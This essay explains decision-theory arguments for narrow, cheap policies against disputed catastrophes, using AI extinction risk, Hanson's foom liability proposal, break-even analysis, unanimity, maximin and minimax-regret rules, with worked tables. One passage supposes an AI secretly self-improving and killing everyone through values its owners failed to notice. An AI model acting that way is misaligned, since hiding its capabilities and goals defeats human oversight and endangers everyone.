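# Narrow policies against unlikely catastrophes, and the argument that they are robust

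## What is a narrow policy against an unlikely catastrophe?

Governments often have to decide what to do about a possible catastrophe while some informed people think the danger negligible and others think it probable. One proposed response is a narrow policy, which helps greatly if the danger is real and has little downside if it is not, so that people with very different estimates can all accept it. This reasoning appears in decision theory, insurance and the economics of disasters. Much of the recent argument about it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), where estimates of the danger differ unusually widely.

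Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe (one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) cover almost the whole scale. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which suggests that a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average.

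Part of the wider spread comes from people answering different questions. According to the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts, where a catastrophe meant at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Estimates also depend on assumptions about the technology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity in some five-year period before 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Clearer questions would reduce the disagreement somewhat but not remove it, since the researchers in Kauk's summary were all answering the same question.

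Kauk also put that question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and their answers clustered around 10%. Kauk points out that these answers probably reflect published polls and the choices developers made in training the models, so they don't supply the missing consensus.

In *Foom Liability* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to choose policy without waiting for estimates of a catastrophe's likelihood to converge. He was writing about "foom", a scenario in which an AI system working on its own improvement makes a huge and secret advance, gains ability very fast, and kills everyone by acting on radically changed values that its owners did not notice in time. Hanson had debated the likelihood of foom at length in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer far more worried about it than he is (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Alignment Forum).

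Hanson described himself as less worried than some about extreme near-term scenarios, but he disliked "policy being sensitive to my or anyone else's risk estimates". He wanted measures that would bring large benefits if the risk of foom is high and impose little burden if it is low. Doing nothing would impose no burden, and a total ban on AI research might well bring large benefits if foom is coming. The aim is demanding because a single measure has to meet both conditions, and has to do so for people who disagree about whether the catastrophe is unlikely.

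### Risk, uncertainty and robustness

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. The rows are the available actions, and the columns are the *states of the world*, the conditions that the person choosing cannot control but that affect how each action turns out. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma uses the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat without knowing whether it is seaworthy. The simplest table for a policy against a catastrophe has one state in which the catastrophe will come unless somebody acts and another in which it was never going to come. One row is always the *status quo*, which here means leaving the present rules as they are.

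The standard way to choose between rows is by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In Thoma's example, a year on a sound boat is worth 200, a year on an unsound one is worth 20, and staying at home is worth 100 either way. If the boat is equally likely to be sound or unsound, going has an expected value of 110, so the person should go. But suppose a friend with exactly the same tastes thinks the boat is only 40% likely to be sound. For the friend, going has an expected value of 92, so staying at home is better. Hanson's complaint is about policies like this, where a small disagreement about probabilities can change which choice is best.

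Ten points would matter less if the two friends could look up the right figure. People often can. A fire insurer, for example, has records of many houses and knows roughly what share of them burn each year. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved the word *risk* for this kind of measurable chance. He used *uncertainty* for the kind nobody can measure, typically because the situation is so unusual that there are no similar cases to count. Extinction through AI is a very clear example of Knight's uncertainty. Axios says in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

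Knight observed that someone facing uncertainty about a single case can still act, by turning their opinion into something like a probability and treating it as they would any other. So Yampolskiy can act on his 99%, and LeCun on his zero. The difficulty begins when they have to share a policy, because there is no record of past cases against which either could check the other's estimate.

(Outside Knight's scheme the word "risk" usually covers both kinds. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, for instance, uses it for any chance, known or unknown, of an outcome worse than the status quo. Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six is a risk in this broad sense, and so is a radically new technology whose dangers nobody can yet list. "Risk of catastrophe" has the broad sense too.)

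People can disagree about more than the probability of a catastrophe. Researchers who study long-term planning use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model of how things work, or the possible outcomes. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) treat it as the most severe of four levels of uncertainty, and they add disagreement about how much the various outcomes matter. Climate planning is one of their main examples. Foom also qualifies. Hanson expects AI to transform the world gradually, through many systems and many firms, while Yudkowsky argued in their debate for a sudden jump by a single system. Their probabilities differ because they expect the technology to develop differently, so averaging the two numbers would not produce an account of AI development that either of them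 believes.

*Tail risk* is the chance of an outcome far worse than the expected one. The name comes from graphs of probability, in which common outcomes form a hump and rare, extreme ones form a thin tail at either end. Not every large loss is an outcome of this kind. Stefánsson opens with the train fire at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people. The regional governor called it a catastrophe, but Stefánsson observes that few people would use that word for the same number of deaths spread over months of road accidents. One definition he discusses counts an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a set threshold. Under that definition, whether the road deaths are a catastrophe depends largely on whether one treats them as a single outcome or as many.

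Tail risk and Knight's uncertainty are separate ideas, though they often occur together because rare events leave few records. An asteroid collision is an extreme tail risk, but astronomers can calculate its probability with good confidence, so there is much less need for an asteroid policy that works regardless of the estimate.

When the estimates really are in dispute, the usual advice is to look for a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across the whole range of probabilities or models that informed people hold. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* contrasts this with the more familiar aim of finding the optimal policy for a single best estimate. Marchau and colleagues give the example of leaving an umbrella in the boot of the car. This is rarely the best choice for the day's weather, since the umbrella takes up room on dry days and a raincoat would be better in a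 downpour, but it does tolerably in both and requires no forecast.

"Acceptably well" is a weaker standard than "better than doing nothing whatever the truth turns out to be". A robust policy can do slightly worse than doing nothing in some states of the world, and nearly all robust policies do, just as carrying an umbrella is a waste if it never rains. But the loss has to be one that people who expected that state would accept.

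### What makes a measure narrow

People call a measure narrow for at least three reasons: it binds few people, it changes few outcomes, or it costs little money. A city worried about house fires, for example, could require a smoke alarm in every home or ban cooking.

The alarm rule binds every household, so it would be about as broad as a law can be if narrowness meant binding few people. People can still cook dinner as before, though. Apart from false alarms, the rule affects them only on the night of a fire, and they pay for a small device and its batteries. The cooking ban binds the same people and may cost less up front, because nobody has to buy anything. But it changes every evening in every home, including the great majority of homes where no fire would ever have started.

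Other combinations are possible. The city could ban cooking for one tenant with a history of kitchen fires, which would restrict only him but affect every dinner he has. Or it could station a firefighter in every kitchen, which would bankrupt the city but let everyone cook as they please and change outcomes only when a pan caught fire.

The argument for narrow measures requires that they change few outcomes and cost little money, but they can bind many people. If no catastrophe was coming, a measure has nothing to prevent, so any money it uses up and any good things it stops are losses with no gain in safety to offset them. The firefighters cost too much, and the cooking ban stops too many good things. The number of people who must comply matters for fairness and politics, and it can raise the total cost, since a million alarms cost more than one. Yet a rule that requires almost nothing of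 a million people may still do less total harm than a rule that takes away one person's livelihood.

A *narrow measure* is a policy whose effects fall almost wholly in the catastrophic case and which has few downsides otherwise. A *broad measure* reduces the risk more but also changes much that would have gone well without it. The cooking ban, a broad measure, would prevent fires, whereas an alarm only wakes people up once a fire has started. Somebody convinced that the building will burn tonight would not be content with an alarm. That person needs a measure that does enough good in the catastrophic case, and a narrow measure that fails to do so is not robust.

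Narrow policies are easy to confuse with a general precautionary principle and with general resilience. Under a general precautionary principle, policymakers should guard against serious harms even without proof that they will occur, which can support very burdensome restrictions. A narrow policy, by contrast, must impose little burden if the fear proves groundless. General resilience is the capacity to recover from many kinds of shocks, whereas a narrow policy targets one particular catastrophe and may do nothing about the rest.

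Whether a measure is narrow is a factual question, but people can disagree about it as sharply as they do about the catastrophe. Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that some AI policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation, and a claim like this would have to be true for a policy to count as narrow. Hanson's candidate was a liability rule that would impose extra damages when an AI system causes actual harm, rising with the number of foom-like features that contributed to it. He would also require insurance where the harm could exceed what the owner can pay. Yudkowsky, who is worried about the catastrophe, said he could see such a regime helping if governments enforced it worldwide. That condition would be hard to meet, but his response is some evidence that a measure can appeal to people with very different estimates of the risk.

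Another post titled *Foom Liability* (2023), on the blog *Bayesian Investor*, is less favorable about the rule's cost. It reports a first reaction that the rule would amount to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A first reaction is weak evidence, but one could check whether insurers would cover careful developers at an affordable price. If they would, most AI work would continue and the rule would resemble the smoke alarm. If no insurer would write the policy at any price, developers who needed cover would have to stop, and the rule would be much closer to the ban on cooking.

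## Why can people who disagree about the risk agree on the measure?

A little arithmetic shows how far apart two people's estimates can be before they want different policies. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe comes if nobody acts, and L the loss if it does. Let r be the share of that loss that a measure would prevent, and c the measure's cost, which people pay whether or not the danger was real. Compared with leaving things as they are, the measure's *net benefit* is

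p × r × L − c

The same product appears in work on security spending. Nieman Watchdog, a Harvard journalism site, calculates the benefit of a security measure by multiplying the probability of a successful attack, the losses from it, and the reduction in risk. An r of 30% gives the same expected saving whether it means that the measure prevents three catastrophes in ten or that it makes every catastrophe 30% less bad.

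Setting the net benefit to zero gives the *break-even probability*, c ÷ (r × L), which can be calculated without knowing p. A person should prefer the measure to doing nothing exactly when their estimate of p is above this figure. If a measure breaks even at 0.1%, people who put the danger at 1% and people who put it at 50% should both prefer it to doing nothing, so they don't need to settle their disagreement to make that choice.

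Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units. A narrow measure would prevent 30% of the loss and cost 2 units, while a broad measure would prevent 80% and cost 100. The narrow measure breaks even when the probability of the catastrophe is 2 ÷ 3,000, or 0.067% (one in 1,500). The broad measure breaks even at 100 ÷ 8,000, or 1.25%. It also prevents 5,000 units more of the loss for an extra cost of 98, so it becomes the better measure once the probability passes 98 ÷ 5,000, or 1.96%.

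| Probability of catastrophe | Net benefit of narrow measure | Net benefit of broad measure | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −1.7 | −99.2 | Do nothing |
| 0.1% | 1 | −92 | Narrow |
| 1% | 28 | −20 | Narrow |
| 1.5% | 43 | 20 | Narrow |
| 10% | 298 | 700 | Broad |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% disagree by a factor of a hundred, but both would gain from the narrow measure. They agree only that it is better than doing nothing. The person at 10% would gain another 402 from the broad measure and so has good reason to keep asking for it. The narrow measure is the best of the three choices only for estimates between 0.067% and 1.96%.

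The narrow measure has a lower break-even probability than the broad one because it is so much cheaper. It prevents much less of the loss, which alone would raise its break-even probability by a factor of about 2.7, but it costs 50 times less, so its break-even probability ends up about 19 times lower. Even a perfect version of the narrow measure, one that prevented the whole loss for the same cost, would break even at 0.02%, only a bit more than three times lower than the actual measure. Cutting the cost, however, can lower the break-even probability without limit. Someone who wants to win over sceptics will therefore usually get further by making a reasonably effective measure cheaper than by making it more effective.

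Regulators already use this reasoning. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, describes *breakeven analysis* in *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) as standard practice in US agencies that cannot put a figure on a rule's benefits. One of his examples is a rule that costs $5 billion and might avert a $1 trillion financial crisis. The rule pays for itself if it has at least a 1 in 200 chance of averting the crisis, so officials who think the chance is 1% and those who think it is 10% can both vote for it.

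The government's guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, calls figures like 1.25% and 1.96% "switch points", the values at which a rule's net benefit changes sign or a different option becomes preferable. Sunstein was quoting the 2003 version. The Office of Management and Budget replaced that version in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

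Break-even analysis still requires a judgement about probability, but it changes the question from "how likely is the catastrophe?" to "is it more likely than one in 1,500?", which is often much easier to answer. Sunstein thinks the method is most helpful when an agency can put a lower or upper bound on the benefits. He acknowledges that without such a bound, a critic might call the exercise little more than a hunch.

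### When does everyone agree?

The *unanimity test* is one strict reading of "everyone can agree". A measure passes only if it is better than the status quo under every probability in the accepted range. If a measure reduces the loss, its net benefit rises steadily with p, so only the lowest estimate needs checking. If a group's estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the narrow measure passes, with a net benefit of 1 at 0.1%. The broad measure fails because its net benefit is −92 at 0.1%, even though it is 700 at 10%.

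If someone at 0.01% joins the group, the narrow measure fails the unanimity test too. If anyone's estimate is exactly zero, every measure that costs anything fails. That would happen with AI if the group spanned the middle 90% of answers in the survey that Kauk summarised, because that range starts at 0%.

So the claim that everyone can agree needs some softening. Either the group leaves out the very lowest estimates, or the people who hold them accept a small loss. In the example, someone certain that no catastrophe is coming loses 2 under the narrow measure and 100 under the broad one. A robust policy only has to do acceptably well across the range, and many people would accept a loss of 2 as the price of a settlement. (Maximin and minimax regret are two more formal ways of weighing small losses like this against large ones.)

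The unanimity test derives from work that the economist Truman Bewley first circulated in 1986. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, starts from Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and drops economists' usual assumption that a person can rank any two options. His decision maker has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and prefers one option to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. If one option has the higher expected value under some distributions and the other does under others, the person has no preference between them.

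To determine what such a person does, Bewley adds an assumption he calls *inertia*, under which the person keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution. He was describing one person's choices, but the idea also applies to a group if we treat each member's estimate as one of the distributions.

Inertia gives the status quo a very large advantage, so the same group can end up with a different policy purely because of where it started. If the group whose estimates run from 0.1% to 10% starts with no policy, it adopts the narrow measure and refuses the broad one. If it had instead inherited the broad measure from an earlier government, it would keep it, because repeal would lose 700 if the 10% estimate is right. It would also refuse to swap the broad measure for the narrow one, because that would lose 402 at 10%.

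Bewley called inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", not a requirement of it. Without inertia, he argued, someone who chose haphazardly among options they could not rank might trade in a circle, paying a little at each exchange. Inertia also spares people from constantly revising their plans. These are decent reasons for sticking with *some* policy, but they don't show that the existing policy is safe, and in the case of a catastrophe doing nothing may be the most dangerous choice.

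Bewley thinks inertia can explain why people are reluctant to buy insurance when the probability of a loss is vague. Inertia would also hold back precautions against catastrophe. The less anyone knows about a danger, the wider the range of probabilities a group has to accept, and the harder it becomes for any precaution to pass. People who think ignorance is itself a reason for caution will find this backwards. For them, the unanimity test works better as a sufficient condition, where a measure that passes has a very strong case but one that fails may still be a good idea.

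### Judging a measure by every belief in turn

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) derives a similar test from the study of financial markets. It begins with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about what was inside a pillow. Joe thought the filling was 90% likely to be natural, and Bob thought it was 10% likely. The loser would pay the winner $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then buy a new one for $50. Each expected to make $35 after accounting for the new pillow.

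Both men wanted the bet, but only because they disagreed about the pillow. Under the *Pareto principle*, the usual rule in economics that society should endorse whatever everyone affected prefers, it should have gone ahead. Yet the bet would only move $100 from one man to the other and destroy a good pillow, so together they would lose $50 whichever man was right.

For this reason Brunnermeier and colleagues ignore what each person wants under his own belief. Under their *belief-neutral criterion*, the planner applies a single belief to everybody, adds up the expected welfare, and repeats this for every belief in a "reasonable" set, which normally contains all the weighted averages of the beliefs people hold. One option is belief-neutral superior to another if total welfare is at least as high under every belief in the set and higher under at least one. The pillow bet is inferior to not betting,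 and the planner can know this without learning what was in the pillow.

For a single catastrophe, the weighted averages are all the probabilities between the lowest and highest estimates. So for the group whose estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the narrow measure is belief-neutral superior to doing nothing, and the criterion does not rank the broad measure against doing nothing. Bewley's rule gives the same result, although Brunnermeier and colleagues note that Bewley was considering one decision maker with many beliefs, while they consider many people with one belief each. Hanson's stated aim in *Foom Liability* is close to theirs, since he wants policies that promote "total welfare" over a wide range of assumptions.

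A variation on the pillow story is closer to catastrophe policy. Suppose Bob thinks it 90% likely that the pillow contains poison, and that removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open costs $50 if Joe is right and gains $100 if Bob is right. Under Joe's belief the pair and the public lose $35 on average, and under Bob's they gain $85. Cutting the pillow open breaks even when the chance of poison is one in three, which lies between the two men's estimates, so the criterion gives no answer. But a test for poison that cost $5 and still brought the gain of $100 would be worth having under both men's beliefs, because even Joe thinks there is a 10% chance of poison.

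Where the criterion is inconclusive, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner to avoid intervening in the market. The default is therefore whatever people would do if left alone, which isn't always the status quo. In the poison story both men still want to bet, so the planner would let them cut the pillow open. With a catastrophe, leaving people alone usually means having no policy, so for a group that starts without one, the default has much the same effect as inertia.

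The criterion also depends on a premise that is easier to defend in finance than in disputes about catastrophe. The planner has to be sure that some of the beliefs are distorted, for instance by overconfidence, even without knowing whose. Brunnermeier and colleagues deliberately set aside disagreement that comes from different starting assumptions. In the case of AI, different starting assumptions seem to explain a good deal of the disagreement, and nobody has a reliable way to separate them from bias. (*Robust Social Planning* (2025) develops the idea for a planner who has to choose among people's models while fearing that the models are wrong.)

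### Whose estimates count?

Both tests depend heavily on which probabilities go into the range. In the example, the narrow measure passes if the lowest accepted estimate is 0.07% and fails if it is 0.06%. People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can therefore easily end up arguing about whose view is reasonable.

Shared evidence sometimes settles whether a measure is worthwhile. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss drivers who all know the average accident rate but each believe that accidents happen to other people. Since everyone accepts the average, a planner can rule out any set of beliefs that conflicts with it and then judge whether a seat-belt law is worthwhile. But there is no agreed average rate for an unprecedented catastrophe. Brunnermeier and colleagues also allow a planner to drop beliefs known to be wrong, or to add beliefs nobody in the group holds, but this requires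 knowledge that people arguing about such an event mostly lack.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) offers a partial safeguard. In one of its examples, two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform from which each would gain 30 if the world turns out well and lose 70 if it turns out badly. The reform breaks even if the good outcome is 70% likely. Ann accepts any probability from 60% to 80%, and Bob accepts any from 20% to 30%. Neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. But if society adopted 80% as its official probability, which is within the span of their views, the reform would go through.

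Kurata and Nakamura show that, to prevent this, society's range has to include at least one weighted average of every pair made up of a probability Ann accepts and one Bob accepts. Since 60% and 30% are one such pair, the range has to include some figure from 30% to 60%, and the reform fails under any such figure. A committee following this rule could not choose probabilities that lead it to approve a measure none of its members endorses.

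Sceptics may also consent because somebody else pays. Imagine two people who would each bear half of the loss of 10,000. One puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 0.01%, and the worried one offers to pay the whole cost of the narrow measure. She expects a net gain of 148. The sceptic pays nothing for protection worth 0.15 by his own estimate, so he has no reason to object.

Whether this counts as real agreement depends on the definition. In *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) require that everyone prefer the change and that some single belief would justify it for each of them if they all held it. The arrangement passes, because both people would gain if they both put the risk at 10%. In *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013) also consider a stricter rule, under which everyone must be better off according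 to *each* person's belief. The arrangement fails this rule, because the sceptic thinks his neighbour is paying 2 for something worth 0.15.

Gayer and colleagues illustrate the difference with Ada, an entrepreneur who thinks her company is 90% likely to succeed and will work sixteen hours a day for three years to build it. Her investor, Babbage, thinks the chance is closer to 30%. He is happy to invest because the potential profit is large enough even at those odds, but he would tell his own daughter not to do what Ada is doing. In politics the weaker kind of agreement may often be enough, because a sceptic can accept spending he considers wasteful when the money isn't his.

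### How quickly the agreement can shrink

In the example so far, we have assumed that the narrow measure works and that its cost is known. Small changes to either assumption make a big difference.

| Version of the narrow measure | Share of loss prevented | Total cost | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 30% | 2 | 0.067% |
| Barely works | 1% | 2 | 2% |
| Has a side cost of 50 | 30% | 52 | 1.73% |
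| Barely works and has the side cost | 1% | 52 | 52% |

If the narrow measure prevents only 1% of the loss, it breaks even at a risk of 2%, thirty times the previous threshold. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, and had expected to gain 28, now expects to lose 1. The measure is also no longer anyone's best choice, because doing nothing is better below a risk of 1.25% and the broad measure is better above it. The narrow measure is still cheap, but it works so poorly that buying it would mostly waste a small amount of money.

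A side cost of 50 does similar damage. It might arise because the measure delays useful products or gives away secrets in ways its designers did not foresee. The measure then breaks even at 1.73%, and anyone whose estimate is that high would again do better with the broad measure. Whether a measure is narrow depends on what it actually does, so this one was never narrow, even if everyone who voted for it thought it was. Side effects that make the catastrophe more likely are worse, because they can turn r negative. The people most worried about the catastrophe should then object most strongly.

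Regulators can easily overlook r when the possible loss is enormous. In another of Sunstein's examples, simplified from real practice, an agency wants airport scanners that cost $900 million. It reasons that one terrorist attack could cost far more, so the scanners are justified even if the probability of averting an attack is very small. The probability required depends on the loss. If an attack would cost $90 billion, the scanners need at least a 1% chance of averting one to justify their cost, and the agency would have to give some reason to think they have it.

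Sunstein's example of a rule against prison rape rests on better evidence. The agency estimated that at least 160,000 rapes occurred each year, so it didn't have to guess whether the harm would happen. If society values preventing each rape at $500,000, preventing 1% of them is worth $800 million a year, which exceeds the rule's annual cost of $470 million. The agency didn't know r, but it had good reason to expect at least 1%. There is usually no such record for a measure against a catastrophe that has never happened, so people have to estimate p and r together.

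The more likely someone thinks the catastrophe is, the less effective the measure has to be to justify its cost. The formula implies that the narrow measure is worth its cost if r is above c ÷ (p × L). At a probability of 10%, the measure only has to prevent 0.2% of the loss, while at 0.1% it has to prevent 20%. Worried people can therefore support a precaution they expect to fail nearly every time, but a sceptic needs it to work fairly well.

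People who disagree about p will often disagree about r too, because those who expect a catastrophe to happen in different ways will also disagree about what would stop it. Suppose one person puts the danger at 10% but expects it to arrive so suddenly that the narrow measure would prevent only 0.1% of the loss. Another puts the danger at 0.01% but thinks the measure would prevent 30%. The measure has an expected net loss of 1 on the first person's estimates and 1.7 on the second's, so both should vote no. If a committee averaged their probabilities and their views of the measure separately, it would get a danger of about 5% and a prevention rate of about 15%. The net benefit would then be about 73, and the committee would adopt a measure that both its experts reject. It can avoid this by working out the net benefit on each person's estimates before averaging.

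### Differences in values

People also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. Someone who gives little weight to future generations might put the loss at 1,000 where another person puts it at 10,000. Since p and L enter the formula only as a product, this has the same effect as a tenfold disagreement about the probability. For the person who sees the smaller loss, the narrow measure breaks even at a probability of 0.67%. A low cost makes agreement easier here too, as long as everyone wants to avoid the catastrophe and nobody objects to the measure in itself.

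Opposed interests are harder to deal with. In another example from Kurata and Nakamura, Ann and Bob accept the same range of probabilities, from 20% to 80%, but want different things. Under a reform, Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70 in one state of the world, and the reverse happens in the other. At one probability in the range, Ann gains 10 on average, and at another, Bob does. So neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, and if society treats this as a consensus, it can't say so either. Yet the reform leaves the two of them 40 worse off in total in either state. Kurata and Nakamura call this *spurious unanimity*, agreement that exists only because the disagreements cancel out.

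Economists have found this problem very hard to remove in general. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that, when people's beliefs differ, a society that always respects unanimous preferences ends up with a dictator, a single person whose preferences decide everything. The paper also proves a new, similar result for societies that can treat people's beliefs more flexibly. These theorems are about groups whose members may want different things, so they do not rule out agreement on a narrow measure among people who all want to avoid the same disaster. But they are a reason to check that the people agreeing do want the same thing.

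The costs may also fall on only some of the people who disagree. Suppose the developers of a dangerous technology pay the whole cost of the narrow measure and would bear one hundredth of the loss in a catastrophe. The measure still breaks even at a risk of 0.067% for society as a whole, but at 6.7% for the developers. A developer who puts the risk at 1% would vote against the measure, while a neighbour who has the same estimate but pays nothing would vote for it.

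## Which decision rule favours the narrow measure?

For the group whose estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, the narrow measure passes the unanimity test and the broad one fails. But unanimity is only one way to define "robust" precisely, and two of the best-known alternatives favour the broad measure on the same numbers.

The difference is easier to see by comparing total expected losses, which are the cost of a measure plus the expected damage it fails to prevent. If the catastrophe has probability p, the expected loss is 10,000p with no measure, 7,000p + 2 with the narrow measure, and 2,000p + 100 with the broad measure.

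| Option | Expected loss at 0.1% | Expected loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 1,000 |
| Narrow measure | 9 | 702 |
| Broad measure | 102 | 300 |

### Maximin

*Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst case is best. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's version (*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, 1986), the decision maker has a set of probabilities instead of one, and an option's worst case is its lowest expected value under any of them. All three options do worst at 10%, so only the right-hand column matters. Maximin favours the broad measure, which has the smallest loss in that column, 300.

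Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted to explain an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls that are either red or black. One has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. People can win $100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. Many don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix. No single probability fits these preferences, since someone who thinks red and black equally likely in the second urn should find it as good as the first. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed that people consider many possible mixes and judge each bet by the least favourable one.

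A person can use maximin and the unanimity test for different purposes. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes choices that a person can convince others are right from choices that others can't convince her are wrong. It uses unanimity for the first kind and maximin for the second. In the example, a planner can prove to the whole group that the narrow measure beats doing nothing. She can't prove that the broad measure beats the narrow one, but she still has to choose, and maximin would lead her to the broad measure.

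Gilboa and colleagues need a strong assumption, which they call *caution*, to get from unanimity to maximin. Under this assumption, a person takes an option with a certain value unless there is proof that the uncertain alternative is better. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find it unreasonable to judge everything by its worst case.

Caution can also favour doing nothing. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a planner who knows how much good an existing policy does but not how much a proposed replacement would do. If the replacement might be worse, maximin always keeps the existing policy, however many people would vote for the change. In the catastrophe example, doing nothing has the widest range of expected losses, so maximin favours action. But if nobody knew whether the broad measure would cost 100 or 600, its worst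 expected loss would rise to 800, and maximin would favour the narrow measure.

An older version of maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, compares the worst outcomes without using probabilities, so it can favour very expensive measures. If the broad measure cost 5,000, the total loss in a catastrophe would be 7,000, against 7,002 with the narrow measure. Wald's rule would still favour the broad measure, although choosing it would leave us 4,998 worse off if the danger was imaginary and only 2 better off if it was real. The statistician Leonard Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic", as Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making*. With probabilities capped at 10%, maximin is less extreme and stops favouring the broad measure once it costs more than 502.

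Savage also complained that maximin can make evidence irrelevant. Similarly, in the example, if new research persuaded most of the group to lower their estimates but one reasonable person stayed at 10%, the maximin choice would not change.

### Minimax regret

Savage himself suggested *minimax regret*. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes regret as a measure of how much worse a decision is because people don't know the truth.

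| Option | Regret at 0.1% | Regret at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 700 | 700 |
| Narrow measure | 0 | 402 | 402 |
| Broad measure | 93 | 0 | 93 |

The broad measure wins again. It wastes 93 if the lowest estimate is right, while the narrow measure gives up 402 if the highest one is. (Probabilities in between never produce a larger regret than both ends do, so there is no need to check them.)

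Minimax regret avoids the worst fault of Wald's rule, which is that a tiny difference between options in a disaster can settle the whole decision even when they all do badly there. If the broad measure cost 5,000, its regret would be 5,000 when no catastrophe was coming, while the narrow measure's regret would be only 2 in either case. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this advantage as one reason why planners of long-lived infrastructure like the rule.

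They also identify two weaknesses. One is that the result can depend on only a few scenarios, at most n + 1 for a plan with n adjustable quantities. Planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore end up choosing scenarios just as arbitrarily. In the running example, the result depends only on the two ends of the range.

The other weakness is that options nobody will choose can change the decision. Suppose somebody proposes scrapping existing safety rules, which would save 400 but double the expected loss from the catastrophe. The proposal's net benefit would be 390 at a probability of 0.1% and −600 at 10%. Its largest regret is 1,300, so the group would never adopt it. But its high net benefit at 0.1% raises the broad measure's regret there from 93 to 482. The narrow measure's largest regret is still 402, so the rule now favours it.

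An industry that wanted the narrow measure could therefore get it by proposing something much more reckless. Anderson and Zachary warn about this kind of manipulation when planners choose between projects from competing firms. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff called the rule's dependence on unchosen options a very serious objection. Manski replies that this dependence does not by itself cause harm, because the rule never has to choose an option that another option beats in every case. That is true in the example, where each measure is better at some probabilities. But Manski's reply is about a single planner choosing from a fixed list, so it does little to reassure a legislature whose list comes from lobbyists.

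Minimax regret can also recommend a mixture. Manski discusses doctors who don't know which of two treatments is better and can limit the damage from either mistake by giving each treatment to some of their patients. If a country could divide the measures in the same way, it would apply the broad one to about 81% of cases and the narrow one to the rest. The largest regret would then be about 76 instead of 93. This might make sense for flood defences along a coast, where many places face their own disasters, but measures against a danger that threatens everyone at once are much harder to divide.

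### The range matters as much as the rule

Both maximin and minimax regret favour the narrow measure again if the group's highest estimate is low enough. The lowest estimate in the table is always 0.1%.

| Highest accepted probability | Unanimity test | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| 3% | Narrow | Broad | Narrow |
| 10% | Narrow | Broad | Broad |

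Maximin switches from the narrow measure to the broad one at 1.96%, where the broad measure begins to have the lower expected loss. Minimax regret makes the same switch at about 3.8%, where the narrow measure's regret, 5,000p − 98, reaches the 93 that the broad measure could waste.

The rules also give sceptics very different amounts of power. Someone whose estimate is exactly zero can block every costly measure under the unanimity test. Under maximin that person has no influence on the choice, and under minimax regret they would move the changeover point only from 3.8% to about 4%.

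The case for the narrow measure depends on the decision rule and on the range of probabilities people accept. It is strong if everyone's estimates are fairly low, or if a policy needs the consent of sceptics. If some reasonable estimates are high and the group wants to limit the damage from being wrong, the same reasoning about robustness supports the broad measure. People who recommend a narrow policy because it is "robust" should therefore say which rule they are using.

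### Good enough across the range

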